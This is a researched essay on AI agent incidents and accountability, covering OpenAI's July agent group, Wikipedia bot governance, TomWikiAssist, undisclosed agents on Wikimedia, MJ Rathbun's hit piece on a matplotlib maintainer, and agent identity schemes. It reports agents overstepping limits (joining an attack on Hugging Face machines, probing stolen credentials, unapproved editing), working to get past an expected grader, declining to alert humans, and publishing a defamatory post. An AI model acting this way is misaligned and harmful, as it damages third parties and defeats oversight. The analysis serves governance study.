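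Other agents were less scrupulous. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and went ahead when there were none. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, so it changed the work back and posted a veto. Simon calls these customs norms, though he accepts that nobody has yet studied how agents responded to violations. Many of the customs look more like conventions, which agents followed when it suited them.

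The customs could also lead agents to overlook other limits. One agent that had obtained someone's cloud credentials checked only the group's rules, found that no HOLD covered the credentials, and concluded that it was free to see what they could do.

### How one agent came to direct others

PHASEONE[big] arrived about ten hours after the founder's first message. It asked for the founder's notes and mentioned that it had much more of its working budget left. The founder sent a file of findings and unfinished projects. No agent had elected or appointed PHASEONE[big], so it probably rose because it had both an overview of the work and the time to act on it.

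PHASEONE[big] reasoned that it should delegate instead of owning everything, and sent hundreds of assignments. On 9 July it issued roughly 20 percent of all assignments in the group. By 11 July its share had fallen to about 5 percent as other coordinators became more active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that began with PHASEONE[big].

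Simon describes this as an emergent hierarchy, but adds that there is no evidence of stable rank, enforceable commands or control over resources. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained the models to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so the agents may have obeyed an assignment from an unfamiliar agent as they would an ordinary instruction.

The agents also used persuasion. PHASEONE[big] appointed recruiters to find agents willing to run experiments that would help the group but might ruin the volunteers' own exercises. When one volunteer tried to delay by two hours, another agent pressed it to honour its commitment. The volunteer reasoned that fairness required it to go ahead, although the investigators couldn't confirm that it did. The agent that had first suggested one type of experiment prepared to run it, but withdrew after deciding that the risk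 to its own exercise was too great.

This hierarchy depended on machines that its leaders didn't control. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including leading coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them. Unlike these agents, LambdaMOO's players had known who could shut their system down. The coordinator role survived, as CDA23 was coordinating other agents the next day.

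### Refusals and a veto

Few agents objected to the attack. Of the 533 agents that were active when it began and had been in the group for at least four hours, more than 90 percent joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. OpenAI has also reported that some agents "walked away", as Simon notes. Another kept taking part but decided on ethical grounds not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines.

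In the clearest case of one agent restraining another, an agent wanted to e-mail the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, using an account it had no right to use. It first asked the group for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get access to a system, and the first agent gave it up. The veto came under the name 38148C, which also belonged to a leading participant in the attack. That agent objected to deceiving a person even though it had already overstepped several other limits.

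Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents that thought about alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some said that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to report, though they hadn't looked for one. Others took their concerns to the group. For example, one agent saw an exposed private key and called for urgent containment. These agents treated the group as an authority, although most of its members were doing what needed reporting.

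### A check that nobody ran

The July agents had read the research paper behind their exercises. They concluded that a grader would inspect a transcript of each agent's work and fail any agent that hadn't solved the exercise in the intended way. Within hours they had found the answers another way, but they thought they would be disqualified for submitting them. OpenAI's grader didn't read the transcripts and would have accepted the answers. The agents spent most of their effort, including much of the attack, trying to get past the inspection they wrongly expected.

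The mistake made agents that had already seen the answer to their exercise into something like a lower class. Agents in the group called them "poisoned" and sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer. A poisoned agent believed it had little left to lose, so recruiters could press it to volunteer for the experiments most likely to end its run.

Simon uses this episode to separate three things "self-regulation" can mean: coordinating well, believing what is true and staying within one's authority. Signing may have helped the July group to coordinate. It couldn't correct the belief about the grader, because a signature shows who made a claim, not whether it is right. An agent that knew all the facts and verified every signature could still have done what OpenAI had forbidden. Simon suggests that better authentication might even help a false belief spread by making it look well supported.

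He explains the error as a failure of testimony. The agents first got the belief from a document and then from each other. Each repetition seemed to confirm it, but none came from an agent that had watched the grader read a transcript.

The group did correct other mistakes. When working environments began to crash and restart, some agents blamed a shortage of memory, but the theory lost support after others reported restarts while they had plenty of memory free. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and its peers soon showed that it was wrong. All the agents could see the restarts, but an agent stopped running once it submitted its work, so it could not report its mark. A few left programs behind to send messages after they stopped, and the most that Wijk and colleagues saw these reveal was the beginning of the command that started the grader. This fits Simon's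 view that a group's ability to correct itself depends partly on what its members can check.

### Earthquake survivors or exam candidates

Simon argues that the agents built a social network and that "message board" is the wrong name for it. Disaster researchers have found that people who lose their usual means of communication turn to whatever is left, form new groups there, invent shared customs and help strangers at some sacrifice to themselves. Simon saw this on Twitter during the siege of the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi, where competing hashtags gave way to a single one. He argues that the agents did much the same. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, similarly expects more capable agents to form an "ad hoc collective" more often.

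A simpler explanation is that similar models were working on similar problems. About 95 percent of the July group ran on one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest ran on another, GPT-5.6 Sol. They all had the same type of exercise, and many had exactly the same one. Copies of a model that face the same problem will tend to produce the same ideas, which would explain why two agents invented the mailbox separately. Wijk and colleagues also saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed too short to make sense, and suggest that the agents shared context because they were the same or similar models. A reader's comment on the Planned Obsolescence post about the incident proposes that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and that communication was useful for that.

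Simon accepts that shared training could explain the parallel inventions. He replies that explaining where behaviour came from is compatible with explaining how the group was organised, and that a concept borrowed from human crowds should stay if it adds something.

Some of his concepts do. Copies acting independently would not have followed a precedent, inherited a founder's notes or carried out work passed down from PHASEONE[big]. An agent's actions depended on what it had read from others, so the July group was a social network, at least in structure. The case for the wiki group is weaker because Simon's own comparison shows no documented roles or self-sacrifice there.

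The comparison with disasters works less well for motives. People who dig strangers out of rubble risk their own lives for people different from themselves, whereas many of the agents that sacrificed their runs thought they had already failed, and most of those they helped were copies of the same model. Earthquake survivors have also lost a communication channel they were entitled to use, whereas OpenAI had never given these agents one. The military gag order in Israel that Simon studied, during which rumours spread on WhatsApp, is a closer comparison because an authority had restricted the information. Exam candidates passing notes are closer still, especially to the wiki group, and their behaviour can be explained without disaster sociology.

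Simon also suggests that these groups cooperated, when Moltbook's members didn't, because they had a hard task that mattered to them. But he cites a benchmark, Silo-Bench, in which agents could succeed only by combining what they knew. They talked a great deal but often failed, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest tasks, so a shared task is not enough. Researchers could test the simpler account by giving the same exercises to models from several developers and seeing whether they still formed a group.

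### How much coordination there was

Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5 percent of the July group. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that their accounts may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the group was, and may be too charitable about its deceptions.

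The warning affects some findings more than others. The messages in which agents named themselves, vetoed a plan or published a key can be read directly, but the estimated share of assignments that came from PHASEONE[big] depends on how a model classified tens of thousands of messages. The agents also often wrote about teams, owners and deadlines, which can make disorganised work seem organised. During the period under study, they never found the general way past the grader that they wanted, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

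Simon, who worked only from the published accounts, proposes counting how often agents corrected a false claim instead of repeating it. Researchers could do this now with the reconstructed wiki pages, but for the July group they would need the transcripts, which OpenAI has not made public.

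## How Wikipedia and open-source projects deal with software agents

DseWiki had no rules for handling automated edits when its moderator had to clear away thousands of them. The English-language Wikipedia has had a committee for automated editors, in one form or another, since 2004. Wikipedia calls these editors bots, and most are simple programs that do one repetitive job, such as correcting links or undoing vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2016) reports that bots made about 15 percent of all edits across Wikipedia's language editions in 2014.

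People make the rules on Wikipedia, and they must give permission before a program can operate there. Open-source software projects, whose volunteers write code that anyone may use, work similarly. In early 2026, both had to deal with language-model agents that took part without permission.

### Permission to run a bot

Someone who wants to run a bot on Wikipedia first creates a separate account for it. The account's name must make clear that it belongs to a bot, usually by including the word "bot". The operator then files a request, which under Wikipedia's bot policy must include the bot's tasks, whether a person assists it, and when and at what rate it will run.

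*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes how the Bot Approvals Group, a standing committee of programmers and non-programmers, reviews a request to run a bot on Wikipedia. Any editor can raise a concern, and the bot may not run until its operator has dealt with it. The group can also ask for a trial before it decides, and trials can be slow. In February 2024, Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval* still listed CapsuleBot 2 as in an extended trial, about eight months after its request.

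Each approval covers one well-defined task. The bot must usually wait 10 seconds between edits, or 5 if it is fighting vandalism, and explain each edit in a short summary. Its operator must keep answering complaints, or the group can withdraw approval. Any administrator (English Wikipedia had about 1,250 in 2017) can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task. The hardest disputes go to the Arbitration Committee, which acts as a kind of supreme court.

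Wikipedia governs bots mostly by enforcement rather than regimentation. The software doesn't stop an unapproved bot from editing, so somebody has to notice it. Operators don't have to give their legal names, and one applicant in 2024 used the name Butlerblog. Wikipedia considers operators answerable if they read their messages and can switch the bot off.

Addbot is an example of the procedure working well. Adam Shoreland, who worked for Wikimedia Deutschland in Berlin, operated it. Wikipedia articles used to contain hidden links to the same article in other languages. For example, the English page on Japan had a link to the French page "Japon". When a central database called Wikidata began storing these links, millions of the hidden links became unnecessary.

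On 14 February 2013, Shoreland asked permission for Addbot to check the links in each article and delete only those that Wikidata already held. It was the 32nd task he had requested for the bot. The Bot Approvals Group discussed the plan and approved a full run within two days. Shoreland also sought approval from other language editions and set up a page where anyone could see when and where the bot would operate. Between 5 and 25 March, Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia, or about one every 12 seconds, and nobody raised a major objection.

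### Whether good bots fight

Someone who saw only the edit records might think that Addbot was malfunctioning. Tsvetkova and colleagues had only such records, from an earlier period, and concluded that Wikipedia's bots were often in conflict.

Tsvetkova and colleagues looked for reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page. They calculated a short fingerprint of the full text after each edit. If the fingerprint matched that of an earlier version, the edit had undone whatever came in between. Over ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people 3 times. The average for bots was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German Wikipedia.

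Bots also make far more edits than people do. On English Wikipedia, about 0.2 percent of bots' edits reverted another bot, while 7.9 percent of people's edits reverted another person. Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge this, but base their argument more on the pattern of the reverts, which went back and forth between bots much more evenly than between people and sometimes continued for years. When one bot had reverted another, the second had at some point reverted the first in 46 percent of pairs, compared with 9 percent for people. They blame the lack of a formal way for bot owners to coordinate.

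Geiger and Halfaker had each edited Wikipedia for more than ten years, and this account didn't match their experience. They collected a new set of reverts and investigated what the bots had been doing.

| | Tsvetkova and colleagues | Geiger and Halfaker |
|---|---|---|
| Language editions | 13 | 7 |
| Period | 2001 to about 2010 | 2001 to 2016 |
| Evidence | Who reverted whom, when and on which article | The same, plus edit summaries, discussions and bot requests |
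| Treated as conflict | Repeated reverts between bots | Bots with opposing instructions about an article's content |
| Main finding | Bots often undo one another's work, sometimes for years | At most 4 percent of reverts between bots on articles were conflicts, and probably about 0.5 percent |

Many of the supposed fights between bots began when people renamed an article. In February 2009, an editor added spaces around the dash in the title "Japan–United States relations". A page that redirected readers to the article now pointed to the wrong title, so a bot called Xqbot corrected it. Seven months later, another editor removed the spaces, and a bot called DarknessBot changed the redirect back. Because this restored the page's earlier version exactly, DarknessBot had technically reverted Xqbot, although both bots were running the same code and doing the same job.

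Routine work of this kind, on redirects and on links between languages, made up 95.8 percent of reverts between bots on articles. Bots also made routine reverts on other pages. On the page where editors report vandals, for example, one bot adds reports and another removes them after an administrator has dealt with them, which produced 54,946 reverts without any disagreement.

The finding that bots retaliate also depends on how reverts are counted. Tsvetkova and colleagues combined all the reverts between two bots across all articles. If Xqbot cleaned up a DarknessBot edit on one article and DarknessBot cleaned up an Xqbot edit on another, they would count as having reverted each other. Geiger and Halfaker counted each article separately and found that in 93.9 percent of cases the reverted bot never responded.

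Geiger and Halfaker reached the figure of 0.5 percent by looking for pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page, with less than 180 days between edit and revert. They then removed the types of work they had identified as routine, which left 3,007 of 561,936 reverts. This method could miss a slow conflict or one that ended after a single revert. The sorting also relied on edit summaries, which contain whatever the programmer told the bot to write. They checked random samples to reduce this risk.

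In July 2016, a bug made CyberBot II delete parts of references on Wikipedia that it was supposed to repair. Its edit summaries still claimed that it was "rescuing" sources. AnomieBOT kept putting the references back, and the two bots reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages. When editors complained, CyberBot II's owner switched it off, fixed the bug and explained what had gone wrong.

Another real conflict between bots lasted much longer. Mathbot wrote links in a longer form than necessary, FrescoBot shortened them, and Mathbot lengthened them again. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 before anybody noticed. The Bot Approvals Group reviews bots one task at a time, so it can miss conflicts between tasks that are harmless on their own.

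Geiger and Halfaker make the stronger argument, even allowing for Halfaker's job at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia. Tsvetkova and colleagues themselves found that most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between languages, so both sides were largely describing the same edits. But Tsvetkova and colleagues were right that well-meaning bots can get stuck undoing one another's work. These fights ended when somebody contacted a bot owner who could change the code.

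Conflicts between bots and people may matter more than conflicts among bots. Geiger and Halfaker cite earlier research on newcomers whose first contributions were undone by an anti-vandalism bot, and on others who couldn't tell whether they were dealing with a bot or a person.

### An agent with an owner but no permission

In the first week of March 2026, an AI agent with the account name TomWikiAssist began writing Wikipedia articles on subjects such as "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI systems on work that is hard for people to check. Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of Covexent, ran the agent. According to IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026), the agent disclosed its use of AI on its user page and claimed to check every citation against databases of published research.

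Around 6 March, an editor flagged one of the articles as probably written by a language model. When asked, the agent admitted it had never applied for bot approval and said it had relied on a plausible interpretation of the rules. The administrator Chaotic Enby blocked it for automated editing without approval.

The agent then complained in a blog post dated 12 March that editors had "interrogated" it about whether it was real enough to have chosen its own topics, and that it could no longer reply on its talk page. It accepted that the block was fair but called the process uncivil. It also described the case on Moltbook as a form of discrimination, according to tportal's *Izbacili chatbota iz Wikipedije, ovaj počeo prigovarati na blogu*. The same article reports that Jacobs had probably suggested the posts about the ban, so they are poor evidence that the agent resented the ban.

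One editor had also tried to stop the agent by posting a string of text meant to trigger its model's safety mechanisms. If such a string worked reliably, any editor could use it to stop any agent running on that model, including an approved one. A block by an administrator at least leaves a record of who imposed it and why.

On 20 March a new rule, approved by editors 40 votes to 2, took effect. It forbids using a language model to write or rewrite article content, on the grounds that such text often violates the site's rules on verifiability, neutrality and original research. Editors may still use AI for translation and basic copyediting if a person checks the result. The agent was already complaining about its block on 12 March, so the editors must have relied on the older requirement for approval, although tportal and Arora (2026), in *Wikipedia bans AI-written content, bot hits back with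 angry blog posts*, both put the block after the new rule.

Even without the new rule, it's hard to see how TomWikiAssist could have got that approval. Shoreland could explain in two sentences which links Addbot would remove, and anyone could check a few edits to see whether it had removed the right ones. An agent that looks for gaps in an encyclopedia and fills them doesn't have such a well-defined task. A trial would also reveal less about it than about Addbot, because its first 50 articles might be accurate and the next one invented.

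### Edits that nobody declared

TomWikiAssist answered questions about its operator, but on 5 October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation announced that it had found activity by undisclosed agents, which it believes OpenAI was running. The Foundation had started looking after OpenAI's agents appeared elsewhere, including on DseWiki.

Bots on Wikimedia's wikis had to disclose what they were and get community approval, and the OpenAI agents that edited the wikis had done neither (Greig, *Wikimedia Foundation*, 2026). Their edits were mostly tests, and *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that none were on pages that general readers would see. Some edits appeared to be attempts to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to fetch data through Etherpad, the Foundation's public note-taking tool. Others wrote notes there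 about their tasks, though the notes don't seem to have led to any coordination.

The Foundation found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data, but heavy traffic from the agents "may have contributed" to a partial outage of one service in May. Under Wikipedia's bot policy, operators should avoid unnecessary requests and edit at a moderate speed, but they can follow this advice only if they know their agents are on the site.

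The case also shows how Wikipedia divides responsibility. Volunteers decide which edits are acceptable, and the Foundation told reporters in the TomWikiAssist case that it does not set editorial policy. But volunteers can't investigate server traffic, so that work fell to the Foundation. LambdaMOO's wizards tried to separate technical matters from social ones in much the same way. The separation has lasted far longer on Wikipedia, though an agent that edits a page to misuse a tool is both a technical and a social matter.

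### A refused patch and an attack on a maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Volunteers called maintainers decide which changes go into it. By early 2026 the maintainers were receiving many poor contributions written with AI, so they required all new code to involve a human who could show that they understood the change.

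On 10 February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected a change submitted by an account called crabby-rathbun. The account belonged to an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, the program that most of Moltbook's members also run on. The agent made little effort to hide that it was software, and Willison (2026) noted a suspicious sequence of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on its profile.

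The agent had responded to a task for a small improvement in speed, labelled "good first issue". Projects use this label for easy tasks that help new programmers learn. The agent replied to the refusal with a link to a blog post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder", according to SoylentNews' *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request*.

The agent named Shambaugh in the post's title and claimed that he had refused the code because he felt threatened by AI and wanted to protect "his little fiefdom". In his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh wrote that the agent had searched his past contributions for signs of hypocrisy, looked up personal information about him and presented invented details as fact. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the dispute, among them that "research is weaponizable" and that one should fight back.

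The maintainers answered the agent much as they might have answered a rude newcomer. Tim Hoffmann urged it to behave and try to understand the project's policy on AI. Shambaugh told it that the code of conduct applied to all contributors and that he would extend it "grace". The agent's post was later taken down.

Shambaugh calls the episode the first known case of an AI agent doing this outside a test, and connects it to experiments in which models threatened people with blackmail. The comparison is loose, because a blackmailer offers to keep damaging information secret in return for something. This agent published what it had immediately, in an attempt to shame a volunteer into changing a decision.

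### Who was behind MJ Rathbun

In a second post, Shambaugh considered two explanations. Someone might have told the agent to attack him, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Or the agent might have come up with the idea because of its personality file, SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default version of this file includes instructions to have opinions, to be resourceful before asking for help, and to update the file as the agent learns who it is, so an agent's character can change without its owner doing anything.

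The operator came forward in mid-February but stayed anonymous. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to test whether an agent could contribute to open-source projects on its own. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it between several models. The operator apologised to Shambaugh and claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before the agent published it.

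This may be true, but the operator had an obvious reason to say it, and an anonymous statement is hard to check. Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference whether a person ordered the attack, because the agent was willing to do it either way, and one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands. One of his readers objected that it matters a great deal. The reader has a point about blame, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one.

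In either case, the project's maintainers had no person to contact on 11 February 2026 and could only argue with the agent. By contrast, when RussBot and another Wikipedia bot began undoing each other's work in 2009, RussBot's owner noticed, corrected the cause and left a message for the other owner.

Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online about the attack took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its post. Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute that misquoted him. It withdrew the article and admitted that AI had made up the quotations. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* warned that AI agents were also being overhyped, and gave Moltbook as the prime example.

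### Judging the code or the coder

Wikipedia and matplotlib both allow some use of AI, and both insist on a person who takes responsibility for it.

| | Bots on Wikipedia | AI text on Wikipedia | New code for matplotlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Automated edits for an approved task | Translation and basic copyediting | Code from a person who understands it, even if AI helped to write it |
| Not allowed | Automated editing without approval | Articles that a model writes or rewrites | Code that an agent submits by itself |
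| Person responsible | The operator, who must answer complaints | The editor who checks the text | The contributor, who must be able to explain the change |
| Main limit on volume | Approval for each task, and gaps between edits | The time it takes to check the text | The time it takes to understand the code |

The agent's best argument was that a project should judge code by whether it works. If a change makes a program faster and breaks nothing, users benefit no matter who wrote it. TomWikiAssist similarly complained that the editors had asked about its agency and not about the quality of its edits. Projects with a rule against agents will sometimes reject good work, which is a real drawback.

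But judging work on its merits takes volunteers' time. Suppose a review takes half an hour and one in five patches from agents is worth accepting. Reviewers then spend two and a half hours for each patch they accept. If a maintainer could have written the same change in an hour, the project would be better off without the agents' patches. An agent can produce another patch in minutes, so the queue can grow much faster than the number of reviewers. Requiring the person running the agents to understand each patch slows the queue's growth, because one person can understand only so many patches in a week, however many agents they run.

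If agents improved enough that four in five of their patches were worth accepting, matplotlib would spend less than 40 minutes of reviewing for each patch it accepted, and it would lose more by turning agents' patches away. It would still need someone to explain the code or repair it a year later.

After further discussion, the maintainers decided that the disputed patch's gain in speed was too fragile and depended too much on the machine, so they wouldn't have accepted it anyway. One reader told Shambaugh that he could have avoided the quarrel by giving that reason at the start. But the maintainers knew it only after spending more time on the patch, and their rule was meant to save them that time.

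Shambaugh also had a reason unrelated to the quality of the code. He had spent longer describing the task and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to make the change himself, so that a beginner could learn from it and perhaps stay with the project. He considered that effort wasted on "ephemeral" agents. A beginner whose patch failed would still have learned something. An agent with persistent memory could save the lesson too, but its operator could delete it the next day, and the maintainers would have no way of knowing.

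The case for excluding agents is therefore strong for beginners' tasks and for projects with few reviewers. It is weaker where a computer can easily check the work and a known operator is responsible for it, as with Addbot.

Excluding agents may also encourage operators to hide them, since a ban is easiest to enforce against agents that admit what they are. TomWikiAssist said on its user page that it used AI, and MJ Rathbun decorated its profile with lobsters. After seeing what happened to them, an operator might give the next agent a human name and an ordinary photograph. Wikipedia gives operators a reason to disclose their bots, because those who apply to the Bot Approvals Group can get permission to run them. Matplotlib offers less, but someone who understands a patch can still submit it under their own name, even if an agent helped write it. An operator who wants an agent to work alone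 there has no such reason to disclose it.

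## Identifiers, registration and legal responsibility for agents

Permission to run a bot on Wikipedia does not extend to matplotlib. If matplotlib's maintainers had blocked MJ Rathbun, no other project would have known, and the operator could have sent the agent elsewhere under the same name or a new one. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which identify an agent within one domain, from global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet. Several groups are trying to design global identifiers, but they disagree about what an identifier should refer to and who should vouch for it.

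### A tail number for each agent

*Visibility into AI Agents* (January 2024) proposed unique identifiers that would link an agent's actions to its user, developer and deployer, with further information on an attached "agent card". Later that year, Chan, Kolt and colleagues worked out a fuller design in *IDs for AI Systems*. They compare their ID to an aircraft's tail number, which can be used to look up the maintenance and incident history of that particular plane rather than of every Boeing 747.

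The ID belongs to an instance, which is roughly one user's continuing session with an AI system. Two instances of the same system can behave very differently because their users gave them different instructions or an attacker has hijacked one. The ID consists of a set of attributes and an identifier, which has one part for the system and one for the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with these attributes: the system's documentation, a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

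The deployer, meaning the company that runs the system for its users, would issue the ID and vouch for it. Encrypted connections protect against an attacker altering a genuine ID on its way to the recipient. Digital signatures protect against an attacker inventing an ID and attributing it to a respectable deployer, and a cryptographic link between the ID and each output protects against an attacker attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. These measures don't ensure that the information an ID provides is accurate. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document to which a GPT-4 ID would have linked.

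Chan and colleagues also propose rules for when a changed agent keeps its ID. If a user reloads a saved session, it would keep the old ID, since past incidents are still relevant. If a user asks for a second answer and continues from both, each branch would get a new ID and a link to the original session. These rules are sensible for keeping records, but a user can escape a bad record by pasting the old conversation into a new session.

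The design suits OpenClaw agents poorly. They run on their owners' computers, so the only company involved may be the one that supplies the language model. If an owner switches between models, as MJ Rathbun's owner did, each supplier has only part of the record. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service that issues IDs to people who run their own agents, much as Let's Encrypt issues security certificates to websites, but they leave the details for later.

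*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates an agent's ID from two kinds of information it can carry. One comes from identity binding, which checks who a person or company is and links them to the agent, as a registry links a number plate to a driver. Platforms have good reason to want this, since one man defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and streaming them from fake accounts.

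Certification is a signed claim about the agent itself, such as which tools it can use. An unhappy precedent is TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Unchecked certification is most useful to operators with something to hide, and Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the sites TRUSTe certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

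### Agent Cards

Companies already use an Agent Card that contains much less than the card proposed in 2024. It is part of Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that lets agents from different makers exchange messages. Google introduced A2A in April 2025 and handed it to the Linux Foundation two months later.

An A2A agent card is a file at a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, it must include the agent's name, description, version and skills, the kinds of input and output it handles, and the address for contacting it. Naming the provider and signing the card are optional.

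Suppose an agent that plans holidays needs a rental contract translated from Catalan. It reads the cards of several translation agents, picks one that lists Catalan among its skills and sends the contract to the address on the card. The card works well for finding and contacting a translation agent, but the translation service's operator wrote it and may have exaggerated.

A signature on a card gives limited protection. To check one, the reader's software puts the card into a standard layout, so that stray spaces don't matter, and then fetches the signer's key. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the signature itself includes directions to that key. A fraudster could therefore sign a false card with their own key and direct readers to it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* advises readers to guard against this with a trust policy that sets whose signatures they accept and what happens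 when someone withdraws a key.

A valid signature from a trusted company shows that the company signed the agent's card and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the agent can do what the card claims, such as translate Catalan. The card also describes a service rather than a particular agent's history, so a customer who was cheated would have seen the same card as one who was served well.

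### Keys that travel with the agent

An Agent Card stays at its provider's address, but some companies want agents to carry their own proof of identity. SpruceID, for instance, has urged the US government to test two existing standards for this purpose, decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials.

A decentralised identifier ties a name to a pair of keys, like the pair CDA23 used in OpenAI's July group. The agent can sign with these keys on any service that supports the method. A verifiable credential adds a statement signed by someone else. For example, an insurer might state that it covers the agent for up to €10,000 of damage, and the agent could show this to anyone it wants to deal with. Signing with the key proves only that the agent holds it, so the value of the arrangement depends on who signed the credentials.

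A lasting key would let a reporting system like Ye and Steinhardt's recognise returning members, but only if they chose to return under the same key, and creating a new one takes almost no effort. Conversely, if an operator copies an agent along with its secret key, both copies can prove that they are the original.

Even reliable records raise the question of how long to keep them. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should be blacklisted forever. Game theory research suggests that records sustain cooperation because future partners can punish bad behaviour, but that erasing some records can occasionally make people better off. Hadfield and Koh also raise the possibility of agents trading their records in a market for reputation. A buyer could then quickly acquire a long record of good conduct that it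 had not earned.

### What NIST has decided so far

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, began its own project in February 2026 with a draft paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asked the public basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for one task. NIST also listed standards that might be adapted, including OAuth, which lets a program act for a user with limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities.

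NIST received more than 600 responses. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo said in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* that respondents disagreed about whether agents need new standards, but that the larger group preferred to develop existing ones.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October, sets out ten principles. According to Biometric Update's summary, *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the system should record its actions in a log the agent can't alter. The separate identity matters because many agents now use their owners' logins, so the records don't show whether the owner or the agent acted.

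NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten tenets, and it plans a practice guide with worked examples. Internet engineers haven't settled the matter either. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) reports that it came up repeatedly at IETF 127, a meeting of the body that develops many internet standards.

The NIST project started with agents inside companies, where one organisation controls both the agents and the systems they use. The February paper set aside external agents from untrusted sources, although NIST has since decided to cover consumer uses. DseWiki's moderator was facing the kind of agent that the paper set aside. Parnes (2026) complains in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's approach leaves victims exposed. A company with perfect records can investigate its own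 agents, but an outsider still has to work out which company to ask.

### One false message, traced twice

In a hypothetical case, a bakery's bookkeeper receives a message saying that the flour supplier has changed banks, and she pays €4,000 into the new account. The supplier knows nothing about the account. The message came from a sub-agent created by an agent that a man in another country had told to make money.

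Chan and colleagues describe a similar case involving scam phone calls, and their 2024 design would work like this if the messaging service required an ID from every agent:

1. The bakery complains to the messaging service, which finds the sub-agent's ID stored with the message.
2. The ID names the sub-agent's deployer and links to the agent that created it.
3. The police get a warrant for the deployers' logs and follow the link to the first agent.
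4. The first agent's deployer looks up the account that started it.

The IDs won't lead investigators to the man if he runs the sub-agent on his own computer, or uses a deployer that issues no IDs, and sends the message through an ordinary person's account. If he has stolen someone else's ID, it will lead them to an innocent user, so Chan and colleagues think an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation. They also admit that the police could probably have traced the scam calls through internet addresses, so the IDs would mainly save time in this case.

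*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents that have no ID. It uses canaries, which are recognisable pieces of content that an agent reads and its vendor can later search for. For example, if an unidentified agent contacts a bookkeeper, the police might have the bookkeeper reply with a harmless question containing an odd string of characters. When the agent reads the reply, the string passes through the vendor's systems. The vendor then searches for the string and finds the agent's account.

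A careful fraudster could remove the string by having another program reword every incoming message. For such cases, *Who Owns This Agent?* puts the signal in the meaning of the text, where it survives paraphrasing. Filtering it out would also remove content the agent needs to do its job well. In tests on real agents, detection with simple canaries was nearly perfect when nobody tried to evade it, and semantic canaries withstood deliberate attacks.

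But a canary in a reply won't work if the agent never reads replies. There are no vendor records to search if the vendor keeps none, or if someone runs an open model on their own machine. Both schemes also identify only an account. If the company never checked the account holder's name, the police may do better to ask who owns the bank account, since banks must verify their customers.

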